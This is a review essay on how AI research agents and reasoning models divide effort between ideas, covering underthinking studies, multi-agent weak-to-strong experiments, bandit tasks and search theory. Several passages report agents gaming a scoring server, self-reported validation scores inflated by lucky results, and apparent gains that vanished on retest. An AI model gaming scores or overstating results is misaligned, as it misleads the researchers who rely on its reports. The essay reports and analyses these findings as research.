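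The last stage of the run illustrates the second half of that pattern. The agent had gained 0.26 points on ImageNet, a large image dataset, by adapting a less compute-intensive form of attention from a published method called Linformer. It then tried five variations on the same component, and all of them failed. Its notes from this stretch include lines such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it would propose another modification of the same kind. When it did try a structurally different operator, the program crashed at the start. The agent fixed the crash by changing one line, but the next run failed too.

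Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the narrowness to the workflow. An agent that must revert every change that doesn't immediately help cannot develop two designs side by side, or combine two changes that fail separately but might work together. Any model would look attached to its current best design under that rule. They attribute the agent's caution after failures to the model, because no rule required it. This is a reasonable reading of the log, but it rests on one run, and they never tried the same agent under a different workflow.

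### Nine agents on one problem

A single run can't show whether another agent, starting from scratch, would have had the same ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a team of agents at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from the labels of a weaker model that is often wrong. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

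In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student one with 4 billion. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. If $w$ is the teacher's accuracy, $c$ is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $s$ is its accuracy under the method being tested, then

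$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}.$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student could reach 80 per cent with correct labels. A student that reaches 70 per cent has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total. Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They had no prescribed workflow and could have a server score their predictions as often as they liked. They reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

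The result is impressive, but the people and agents didn't work under equal conditions. The people tuned existing methods and spent far fewer hours. The agents could use the scoring server to pick whatever happened to work on the test data, and they sometimes gamed the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated.

The methods' results also depended on the dataset. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset, while the second best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on coding. A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system produced no statistically significant improvement.

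The important comparison for fixation is between two teams of nine agents. In the directed team, which produced the 0.97, each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting point. One was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another to think about reweighting the training data. The undirected team received no starting points. Its agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

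To measure this convergence, Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families:

- self-training (learning from the model's own predictions)
- ensembles
- distillation
- data filtering
- confidence weighting
- changes to the loss function
- unsupervised elicitation
- curricula
- methods using the model's internals
- evolutionary methods
- other

At each step, the researchers calculated the entropy of the families that the active agents were working on. For nine agents, the entropy is about 3.2 bits if each works in a different family, about 1.6 if they split evenly among three families, and zero if they all choose the same one. The undirected team's entropy fell quickly as its agents concentrated on a few families, particularly self-training. The separate starting points largely prevented this.

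The forum might explain some of the convergence, since agents can copy whatever works for others, but it can't explain all of it. In development tests, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before there were any results to copy, and that pool was also heavily skewed towards directions like self-training. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew without removing it. So the model seems to be biased towards certain directions, and nine copies of it share that bias.

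There was a good deal to find elsewhere, as these examples of the agents' methods show.

| Method | Main step | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Finds a signal of the right answer inside the student without using labels, and gives more weight to teacher labels that agree with it | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates where the teacher tends to be wrong and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
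| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own representation of the texts | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains first on labels the teacher is sure of, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |

All five beat the human baseline by a wide margin. The researchers had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail, and an agent that never left self-training would have missed most of those directions. This is the best evidence in this section that a narrow search can hurt results. However, there was only one team in each condition, and the eleven families are so coarse that two ideas can both count as self-training and have little else in common.

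The agents did examine ideas in some depth, however. They usually ran extensive ablations, which identified the parts of a method that improved its results. In development runs without a fixed workflow, they tested an idea's main assumption using little compute before starting full training. Wen and colleagues also argue that such an agent can read the training logs of a failed experiment, fix the settings and rerun it, whereas an evolutionary search that uses only the score might abandon the whole direction.

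### Ideas before any experiment

If models tend to produce certain ideas, their ideas should be similar even before they run any experiments. The comparison that found AI-generated ideas more alike than human papers supports this. It covers 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields, generated by five language models in five scaffolds, with each idea starting from five existing papers. The AI ideas stayed closer to those papers than later human work did, even when the scaffold could search for more papers.

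The ideas were more novel in their methods than in their research questions. About 90 per cent proposed a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5 per cent posed a new research question.

The human papers have an advantage in this comparison because they come from many people with different training and interests, while the AI ideas come from five models with similar prompts. The AI ideas also scored lower on predicted impact, at 0.387 against 0.492, but this prediction is weak. It relies on citations to similar papers, and its scores for human papers had a correlation of only 0.155 with those papers' actual citations. GPT-5.4, the only OpenAI model in the comparison, roughly matched the human papers on predicted impact but covered a narrower range.

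In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to judge ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. In the study, non-reasoning models converged on a narrow "hivemind" of similar ideas. Most current research agents use reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so this result may not apply to them.

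### Narrow and shallow at the same time

The two complaints about agents might describe the same behaviour. If agents tend to start with the same few ideas and test each superficially, a run would contain many experiments that have different names but share one idea. Someone counting the experiments would conclude that the agent keeps switching ideas, while someone comparing the ideas would conclude that it is stuck. The run would be like run C in the bird example, but with a new title for each of the 24 experiments.

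GPT-5.4 in Codex comes close to getting stuck on one idea. On the scientific benchmarks, it committed within the first hour to one long-running script, then waited while the script ran more than a hundred experiments. It was active for only about one of its 12 hours and did not analyse any results during the run. Because it had planned the experiments in advance, none could build on earlier results. Its average improvement was the lowest of the four agents, and Zhong and colleagues think the missing analysis helps to explain why.

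The default Opus run on PFDelta is a different kind of example. Opus used the benchmark's error measure only as an extra term, while the better solution was the result of taking that key component much further. We could call the default run fixated, because Opus settled for an ordinary training recipe, or shallow, because Opus never worked out what the error measure made possible.

The TabPFN agent's six rejected approaches are similarly ambiguous. To the extent that all six were searches for a warning signal inside the model, they were quick tests of one idea.

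Experiments with different names can even be identical. In Li's dashcam campaign, one bug made the program ignore the choice of loss function, and another made it average the features over time whatever method the agents had chosen. Until people found these bugs, experiments that appeared to compare these choices did not. The repetition came from the software rather than the agents' preferences, but it shows that a list of configurations can badly overstate breadth.

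Two other agents look more narrow than shallow. Opus 4.6 worked for nearly all of its 12 hours on the scientific benchmarks, and it read the logs and analysed results before starting each new round. It narrowed its search, but it could at least use earlier results to choose later experiments. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin followed almost always ran an ablation after a success, without being asked.

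Separate runs also don't always converge. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) describes a long run, driven by Claude Sonnet 5, on a problem in mobile networks. A colleague of the researchers used a comparable brief and similar prompts but ended up with a different architecture and a lower score. The researchers attribute this to the agent choosing its next hypothesis partly by chance, so that one early difference can redirect everything after it. Two runs are limited evidence, but they suggest that a model can get stuck on a different idea each time.

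A proper test would compare ideas across many independent runs on the same task and check, within each run, whether later experiments depended on earlier results. Wen and colleagues come closest to this, but their nine runs were not independent because the agents could read each other's findings. For now, the combined explanation fits GPT-5.4 in Codex much better than Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but the two models ran in different scaffolds, so the difference may not come from the models.

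## Does the same thing happen inside a chain of reasoning?

Even without running experiments, a reasoning model can try an approach, check it, drop it and start another in the chain of reasoning it writes before answering. On a geometry problem, it might expand an equation for a few lines and then write "Alternatively, let's use coordinates". These switches are easier to count than changes of research idea because the model writes them down within minutes and researchers can collect thousands of examples. Many of the problems also have known answers, which makes it easier to check whether an abandoned approach could have led to the right one.

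Models do abandon workable approaches while reasoning, but they also abandon many that could not have worked. When they leave a good approach, they often still reach the correct answer but take longer.

### Underthinking

In the best-known study of the problem, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call leaving a promising line of reasoning too soon "underthinking", which is premature switching on a small scale. The paper came out in January 2025 and later appeared at NeurIPS. They mainly studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, open models that newer ones have long since surpassed. They tested the models on the hardest level of MATH500 (high-school competition maths), the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths contest.

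To divide a response into separate "thoughts", the researchers first collected the phrases QwQ used when it changed direction. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, then found such phrases in each response and classified each one as a real change of direction or a habit of style. On average, wrong responses had 418 per cent more switches between thoughts and 225 per cent more tokens than correct ones.

That alone doesn't prove underthinking, because a model that doesn't understand a problem will also try one approach after another. So Wang and colleagues used two other models to score every thought in the wrong responses. Given the problem, the thought and the correct answer, each model produced a confidence score for whether the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the top score. By this standard, more than 70 per cent of wrong responses contained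 at least one correct thought, and many of these thoughts came early.

The 70 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a test on 90 thoughts with known outcomes, the judges accepted about 18 per cent of the incorrect ones. If such errors were independent, a response with six incorrect thoughts would still have a $1 - 0.818^6 \approx 70$ per cent chance of containing at least one that was judged correct, and one response in the study had 25 thoughts. The errors probably aren't independent, so some of the abandoned thoughts may well have been good, but the true share is uncertain. The judges were also given the answer, which the model didn't have.

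Wang and colleagues turned these judgements into a score. If a wrong response is $L$ tokens long and its first correct thought ends at token $C$, its score is the share of the response that comes after that thought:

$$u = \frac{L - C}{L}$$

A response with no correct thought scores zero, since the model had none to abandon. The model's underthinking score on a test is the average of $u$ over all its wrong responses.

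In the response with 25 thoughts, QwQ had a workable approach after 411 tokens but wrote 7,681 in total and ended with a guess. The response's score is $(7681 - 411)/7681 = 0.946$. If a second wrong response contained no correct thought, it would score 0, and the average for the two would be 0.473.

The score covers only wrong responses, so it leaves out switches that led to the right answer. It also isn't consistently lower for more accurate models. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ on all three tests, but its underthinking score was higher on MATH500 (0.654 against 0.582) and GPQA (0.588 against 0.483), and lower on AIME (0.370 against 0.650).

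### A penalty on switching

A more direct test is to prevent some of the switches and see whether the answers improve. At each position $t$, a language model gives every possible next token $v$ a raw score $z_{t,v}$, and a higher score makes the token more likely. Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of a set $\hat{V}$ of switching words such as "alternatively":

$$\hat{z}_{t,v} = z_{t,v} - \alpha \quad \text{if } v \in \hat{V} \text{ and } t < \Psi + \beta$$

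The penalty applies to the first $\beta$ tokens of the current thought, which starts at position $\Psi$. With the chosen settings, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$, it cuts the odds of a switching word to about a twentieth of their usual value ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$) for 600 tokens. After that the model can switch freely. The method requires no retraining.

| Model and test | Accuracy, no penalty (%) | Accuracy, penalty (%) | Switching words, no penalty | Switching words, penalty |
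|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH500 (hardest level) | 83.1 | 83.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, which suggests that some of the switches were harmful. But removing more switches didn't reliably raise accuracy more. QwQ improved most on AIME, by 5.8 points, although its switching words fell by only 14 per cent. On GPQA they fell by 65 per cent and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 used 59 per cent fewer switching words and gained one point, so most of the switches removed probably hadn't been causing wrong answers.

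Telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway didn't help. Its accuracy on AIME was 72.4 per cent with this prompt, slightly lower than without it, though the prompt also asked for brief answers.

### Returning to abandoned thoughts

The penalty discourages good switches as well as bad ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to reverse only the bad ones. When the model writes a switching word, a program sends the thought the model has just left to a process reward model, a separate model trained to score steps of reasoning. If the score is above 0.7, the program deletes the new thought, goes back to the end of the old one and inserts a note beginning "Wait, this seems like a promising idea," and the model continues from there. The program does this at most three times per problem.

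On AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 from 28.9 to 40.0 per cent. The switching penalty raised it to 31.3 per cent, and a general instruction to explore each idea thoroughly left it almost unchanged at 29.0. On AIME 2025, sending the model back after every switch, whatever the score, lowered accuracy from 20.0 to 18.9 per cent, whereas selective returns raised it to 36.7.

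These gains may be much smaller than they appear. Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.69 or 0.71 cut the small model's score on AIME 2024 from 40.0 to 30.0 per cent. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 76.7 per cent at 0.70 but 63.3 at both 0.69 and 0.71, below the 72.6 it scored with no intervention. It is hard to see why a change of 0.01 should have such a large effect.

Chance may be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as averages over 32 responses per problem, but every SmartSwitch score on the 30-problem AIME 2024 test corresponds to a whole number of solved problems, as we would expect from a single run. If each score does come from a single run, three lucky answers would raise it by ten points.

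*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a better test of whether an abandoned thought was worth keeping. It gives the model the problem and the thought, almost completely blocks words such as "wait" and "however", and lets the model continue to an answer. If the answer is correct, it counts the thought as promising and trains the model to prefer this continuation to what it originally wrote. Across four models, average token use fell by 19 to 35 per cent and accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points. The models also improved on programming problems, although this training used only maths.

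This method nearly makes the comparison that the definition of premature switching requires, because it shows what would have happened if the model had not switched. But if the model can reach the answer by either route, switching only wastes time. That may be why the method saved so much text but improved accuracy only modestly.

### Newer models and exact checks

Companies often publish only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the evidence on 2026 models is thinner. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved mathematical problems. It compared the lengths of right and wrong runs for seven of the models, and wrong runs were longer on average for all seven. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 39,900 tokens when wrong and 18,400 when right, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged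 82,400 and 43,800.

The researchers could study the open models' reasoning in more detail. Wrong runs used a larger share of their tokens for exploration, while correct runs used a larger share for planning and verification. Each open model also switched strategies more often on harder problems, and weaker models switched more often than stronger ones.

So newer models still switch more when they struggle. But even an ideal searcher's failed attempts would be longer than its successful ones, because it could stop as soon as it found the answer. Establishing underthinking also requires showing that the abandoned strategies could have worked, which is very hard for an unsolved problem.

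Puzzles allow a much stricter check, because a program can work out whether a correct solution is still reachable from any point in the reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, studied Qwen3-8B on logic-grid puzzles, the 24 Game (combining four numbers to make 24) and planning tasks. A search for switching words flagged some steps as underthinking, but half of those steps left a branch that could no longer lead to a correct solution. A penalty on those words would therefore suppress justified switches as often as premature ones.

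When the model abandoned a live branch, it spent a median of 20.8 per cent of its tokens elsewhere before it returned or the run ended. Yet runs with such an abandonment were hardly more likely to end in a wrong answer than other runs of the same length on the same task (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no difference). The ratio was 2.90 for runs in which the model drew a conclusion that its earlier results did not permit, so on these puzzles mistakes within an approach did more harm than leaving the approach.

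The labels are less reliable than the exact check suggests. Human annotators agreed with only 32 per cent of ARBOR's underthinking flags, and with 27 per cent of flags based on switching words alone.

Many switches are probably justified. According to *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), switching is useful because a failed attempt is evidence about which approach to abandon, and not only because it adds variety. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew reasoning traces as trees and recorded each jump between branches. They found that models with similar accuracy could search very differently, and that the best balance between exploring new solutions and working near old ones depended on the task.

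### Breadth and depth in a board game

The underthinking studies suggest that models would do better with more depth, but a study of game play found an advantage for breadth. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, where players may fill any empty square. Full reasoning was available for 14 of the models, mostly from 2025. For each turn these models played, GPT-5 extracted a tree of the moves the model had considered. Breadth was the number of candidates for the model's next move, and depth was the largest number of moves it looked ahead, counting both players' moves.

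The models looked an average of 1.78 moves ahead. An earlier study estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead, with experts looking further than novices. Models that considered more candidates won more often, and depth no longer predicted wins after controlling for breadth. In a regression of win rate on both, the coefficient for breadth was 0.075 ($p = 0.0025$) and the one for depth was −0.015 ($p = 0.82$).

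The models also made little use of the deeper analysis they did write. For three of them, the researchers deleted parts of the reasoning and asked for a new move. Deleting everything about the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of turns. When the researchers restored only the passages about the move itself and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5 per cent. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

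This is good evidence that long passages of lookahead need not influence a decision, but it doesn't show that looking further ahead is useless. No model looked more than 3.48 moves ahead on average, so the study couldn't compare deep search with shallow search. Breadth and depth also tended to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate with only 14 models. The comparison with people is limited too, because the earlier study inferred human depth from the moves people played, while Chen and colleagues took the models' depth from their written reasoning.

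Ignoring distant positions might be sensible if a model makes more mistakes about the board the further it looks ahead, because its deeper analysis could then mislead it. Looking ahead within a single decision also differs from depth in research, which means learning from one experiment before choosing the next. An agent could be poor at looking ahead and still learn well from its experiments.

Counting switches in written reasoning carries a similar risk, because a switch in the text may not mean that the model's answer changed. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes an experiment that forced models to answer at each step of their reasoning. In about half of the multiple-choice examples, the answer never changed from the one the model gave without reasoning.

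### Exploration with a known best policy

It is hard to say exactly how much switching would be ideal in maths and board games, but bandit tasks are simple enough for researchers to calculate it. In these tasks, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among several machines with unknown average payouts. Exploitation means choosing the machine that looks best so far, and exploration means trying another to learn more about it. Regret is the reward a player loses by not always choosing the best machine. If the payouts follow fixed and known statistical rules, a mathematician can work out the policy with the lowest expected regret.

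Exploration can be random or directed. Random exploration is unpredictable variation in the player's choices. Directed exploration favours options the player knows little about. If one machine has paid about 10 in each of five tries and another has paid 8 in its only try, directed exploration means trying the second machine again.

*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models against people on two such tasks. In one, players chose between two machines with fixed average payouts over ten rounds. Models that reasoned before choosing showed about as much random and directed exploration as the 45 human players. Without reasoning, the models' exploration was less directed.

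The other task had four machines whose average payouts drifted over 300 rounds. Each average moved randomly while being pulled towards 50:

$$\mu_{t+1} = 0.9836\,\mu_t + 0.0164 \times 50 + \text{noise}$$

One machine started at 80, which is 30 above the long-run average of 50. Payouts drift back towards that average, halving the gap about every 42 rounds, so a player who settles on the best machine and never checks the others will eventually fall behind. Reasoning increased directed exploration in this task too, but the models still used directed exploration less effectively than the 31 human players, who had the lowest regret. Some reasoning models came close to them in certain conditions. The standard guarantees for bandit algorithms don't apply when payouts drift, so human performance is a better benchmark here than a theoretical optimum.

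The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. But the contrast between the tasks is relevant to research, where an agent also has to reconsider options it gave up earlier.

### From minutes of reasoning to days of experiments

Underthinking does not necessarily explain why the agents in the six-day runs gave up their ambitious hypotheses so quickly, because a switch within a chain of reasoning is easy to reverse. The abandoned thought is still in the text a few hundred tokens back, and Qwen3-8B returned to between a fifth and seven tenths of the live branches it had left, depending on the puzzle. A research agent that returns to an idea may have deleted the code, lost part of its memory in a restart, or spent the money it would need to try again. The same tendency to switch that might waste a few minutes in a chain of reasoning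 could therefore end an agent's line of research.

The evidence behind each decision also differs. A model working on a maths problem already has all the information it needs and can check each step. A research agent has to wait for experiments, and an extra 600 tokens of thought won't resolve an ambiguous result. Sometimes the agent needs ten more hours of training, and nobody has shown that a model that persists with a line of algebra will also choose to continue a training run for that long.

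Bandits also simplify research because working on a research idea can improve it, but choosing a slot machine doesn't improve the machine. Even the exact checks that Li and colleagues use require a finite puzzle with a verifiable answer, and they say their method doesn't cover open-ended reasoning or agents' work.

The two behaviours could still be connected, since an agent decides during its chain of reasoning whether to drop an idea. If it considers a better follow-up experiment but abandons the thought after two sentences, underthinking would directly cause premature switching. Testing this would require measuring both behaviours in the same runs, which none of these studies did.

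## When does trying many ideas briefly pay?

An agent may be right to abandon most of its ideas after a quick test. If few of them are good, working hard on each could use up the budget before the agent reaches a good one. How long it should stay with an idea depends mostly on how soon a good idea starts to look good, as a short calculation shows.

### Dividing up 24 experiments

Suppose an agent has $B$ experiments and spends $n$ of them on each idea, so it tests $B/n$ ideas. Each idea is good with probability $p$, and $n$ experiments reveal a good idea with probability $q(n)$. Any one idea then leads to a discovery with probability $p\,q(n)$, and the agent's chance of finding at least one good idea is

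$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - p\,q(n)\bigr)^{B/n}$$

Here are the results for a budget of 24 experiments and three invented sets of numbers.

| How soon good ideas show | $p$ | $q(1)$, $q(4)$, $q(12)$ | 24 ideas, 1 experiment each | 6 ideas, 4 each | 2 ideas, 12 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a few experiments | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.38 | **0.54** | 0.33 |
| Often at once | 0.2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | **0.92** | 0.54 | 0.33 |
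| Only after long work | 0.6 | 0.02, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.70 | **0.79** |

In the first row, one experiment rarely reveals anything, four usually do, and twelve add little. Running four experiments on each of six ideas therefore works best, with a success rate of $1 - 0.88^6 \approx 0.54$. The second row changes only $q(1)$, from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises the success rate of trying each idea once to 92 per cent. In the third row, good ideas are common but take many experiments to recognise, so pursuing two ideas at length works best.

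The third row changes both $p$ and $q$, but $q$ matters more. With $p$ back at 0.2, the results would be 0.09, 0.31 and 0.33, so depth would still do slightly better. A high $p$ widens the gap because only the first success counts. At $p = 0.6$, trying six ideas with four experiments each and trying two with twelve each both reveal 1.08 good ideas on average. But the six-idea runs more often find two or three, which counts no more than finding one, and they more often find none.

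The best $n$ is the value that makes $(1 - p\,q(n))^{1/n}$ smallest, and apart from rounding, it doesn't depend on the budget. An agent with ten times the budget should test ten times as many ideas and work on each for just as long. So leftover budget doesn't prove that an agent should have worked longer on an idea, but brief tests help only if the agent uses the budget they save on other ideas. The formula might therefore justify the TabPFN agent's six quick rejections, but not its decision to stop looking with most of its time left.

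Agents don't know $p$ or $q$ in advance, but the general pattern agrees with Zou and colleagues' results on FML-bench, where greedy search tended to do better when improvements were plentiful and broader search when they were rare.

### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation assumes that ideas are good or bad independently of one another. If all 24 were instead versions of one idea, they would all be good or all bad, and the chance of success would be $p\,[1 - (1 - q(n))^{B/n}]$, which cannot exceed $p$. In the second row of the table, the 0.92 for trying everything once would fall to 0.20. This is a serious problem for research agents because their ideas tend to be alike.

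It also assumes that the agent learns nothing from one idea that helps with the next. If each failure in the first row raised the next idea's chance of being good by 0.05, the probability that at least one of six ideas succeeds would rise from 0.54 to 0.73. To benefit, the agent would have to test the ideas one after another and understand why each one failed, which a single quick experiment may not reveal.

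The budget matters again when later steps build on earlier ones. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2021), a study of search in decision trees, finds that an agent with a large budget should follow only two branches at each step and search deep into the tree. As the budget shrinks, the best policy approaches pure breadth, where every sample is used on the first level. The best number of options can be different again when evidence accumulates noisily. In the model of *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021), a decision maker with little sampling time should examine exactly five options, whatever it believed about them beforehand.

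Quick tests can also make bad ideas look good. Of 24 ideas with $p = 0.2$, about 19 are bad, and if a quick test wrongly passes one bad idea in twenty, the agent should expect about one false winner. It then needs more experiments to find out which winners are real. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) saw false gains when it had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The apparent progress made by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs.

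*AIRA2* found a similar effect in Kaggle competitions. When its agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, the system ranked near the 57th percentile of human competitors after 24 hours and was no better after 72. With fixed, hidden validation data, it rose from the 72nd percentile at 24 hours to the 76th at 72 hours. The researchers attribute the stagnation mainly to the search being misled by lucky scores, which become more likely as an agent tries more ideas.

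Finally, the formula treats all good ideas as equally valuable. If a few are worth far more than the rest, missing one of the others matters little, and it makes sense to test more ideas less carefully. Economists reached this conclusion in 2020 about A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) reports their finding that a firm should run many small tests instead of a few large ones when the value of innovations has a "fat tail".

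*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) calculates how to divide 250 million experimental units, such as users, among ideas. If tests require nothing beyond these units and there are plenty of untested ideas, the best number of tests is several orders of magnitude higher than in current practice. Research agents don't meet the first condition, because each idea needs working code and often hours of GPU time before it produces a score.

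### Successive halving

Giving every idea the same number of experiments is wasteful because the first results give some information about which ideas deserve more. Successive halving uses that information by giving every option a small, equal share of the budget, discarding the worse half, giving the rest more, and repeating until one is left. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applies it to choosing the settings of machine-learning models, where each option is one combination of settings and extra budget means more training.

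If there are $m$ options at the start and $|S_k|$ of them survive to round $k$, each survivor gets

$$r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{B}{|S_k|\,\lceil \log_2 m \rceil} \right\rfloor$$

further experiments in that round. With $B = 24$ and eight ideas, each idea gets one experiment, the best four get two more each, and the best two of those get four more each. Every round uses eight experiments. The winner has had seven by the end, whereas an equal split would have given every idea three.

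Jamieson and Talwalkar worked out how large a budget guarantees that the method finds the best option. Let $t_i$ be the number of experiments after which the scores of option $i$ and the best option are sure to be in the right order. An equal split is safe if the budget exceeds $m \times \max_i t_i$, because every option then gets as many experiments as the hardest comparison needs. For successive halving, the corresponding figure is roughly

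$$2\lceil \log_2 m \rceil \Bigl(m + \sum_i t_i\Bigr)$$

Suppose there are 64 ideas. Two experiments each are enough to rule out 62 of them, but the best idea's one close rival takes 100 to rule out. To guarantee finding the best idea, an equal split needs 6,400 experiments, while successive halving needs 3,456. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's tests on real models, successive halving typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than the baselines.

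In practice, nobody knows $t_i$. A model's error can stay flat for a long time and then fall, so the searcher can never entirely rule out that a poor-looking option is the best. Successive halving could eliminate the untuned Transformer, which scores below an LSTM, after the first round. *Hyperband* (2016) hedges against this by running several versions of successive halving with different starting numbers of options. With its default settings and a maximum of 81 units of training per option, it runs five versions, ranging from one that starts each option on a single unit to one that gives every option all 81.

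Successive halving is also harder to apply to research ideas. Training longer with a fixed combination of settings is the same procedure whoever runs it, but an agent testing an idea has to choose each next experiment. An idea's score after four experiments therefore depends partly on how well the agent followed up the first three, and successive halving would discard good ideas that the agent had handled badly.

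### Weitzman's rule for stopping

Successive halving fixes its schedule in advance. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman studied a searcher who can decide after every result whether to continue. The searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value $v$ drawn from a known distribution. Opening a box costs $c$. The searcher may open as many boxes as it likes but keeps only the best prize.

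The solution, as Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, explain, is to give each box a reservation value $\sigma$ that satisfies

$$c = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(v - \sigma,\, 0)\bigr]$$

A searcher who already holds a prize worth a box's reservation value, $\sigma$, gains nothing on average by opening that box. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops once its best prize is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

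In Weitzman's example, box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 to open and contains 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. The searcher should open B first because it has the higher reservation value, even though opening only A yields 62.5 on average after costs and opening only B yields 28. A's reservation value solves $0.5(100 - \sigma) = 15$, which gives 70, and B's solves $0.2(240 - \sigma) = 20$, which gives 140.

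Starting with B yields 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with A. A searcher who finds 240 in B doesn't have to pay to open A, but one who starts with A will want to open B whatever A contains. This is an argument for research agents to test risky, ambitious ideas early, as the agents in the six-day runs did. It doesn't justify their weak tests, because opening a box in this example reveals its contents with certainty.

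A later version of the problem splits each inspection into stages, which makes it more like research. Each stage costs something and reveals a little more, and the searcher can claim a box's prize only after the last stage. Beyhaghi and Cai report that a generalised form of Weitzman's rule is still optimal. Each box has a reservation value that changes as the searcher works on it, and the searcher always works on the box with the highest current value.

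Suppose box B takes two experiments costing 10 each. If the agent runs the first and learns nothing from it, the remaining cost is 10 and the reservation value rises to 190, since $0.2(240 - 190) = 10$. If the first experiment is discouraging and halves the chance of a prize to 0.1, the value is 140, still twice that of A. For a box with a single possible prize, a discouraging result lowers the reservation value below its starting point only if it cuts the chance of the prize by a larger factor than the agent has cut the remaining cost. An agent that drops every idea after one disappointing result ignores the fall in remaining cost. Under this rule, switching is premature when the agent leaves an idea whose reservation value is still the highest.

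Real research breaks several of the rule's conditions. In a passage quoted in *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015), Weitzman warned that the rule could fail if a project yields part of its reward before the search ends. This happens when an agent can publish a modest finding halfway through a project. Ideas are also related, so a result on one should change the agent's estimate of others. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the rule by recalculating the reservation values after every opened box, but Beyhaghi and Cai describe the correlated problem as much harder, with no efficient method that always performs close to the best one. An agent would also have to estimate the distributions itself, which is difficult for an idea that nobody has tried.

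### Short attempts and long ones

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks, provided early evidence on how agents' results change with their time budgets. According to METR, agents outperformed people when both had small budgets and fell behind when both had large ones. If an agent gains little from its later hours, starting a fresh attempt may be a better use of them.

Starting afresh helps only if the new attempt finds something new. METR compares optimisation to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches quickly picks the apples there, and gets nothing more by returning to the same tree. *Expenditure on Agents*, by METR's colleague Cunningham (2026), similarly argues that agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to be unable to do it at all.

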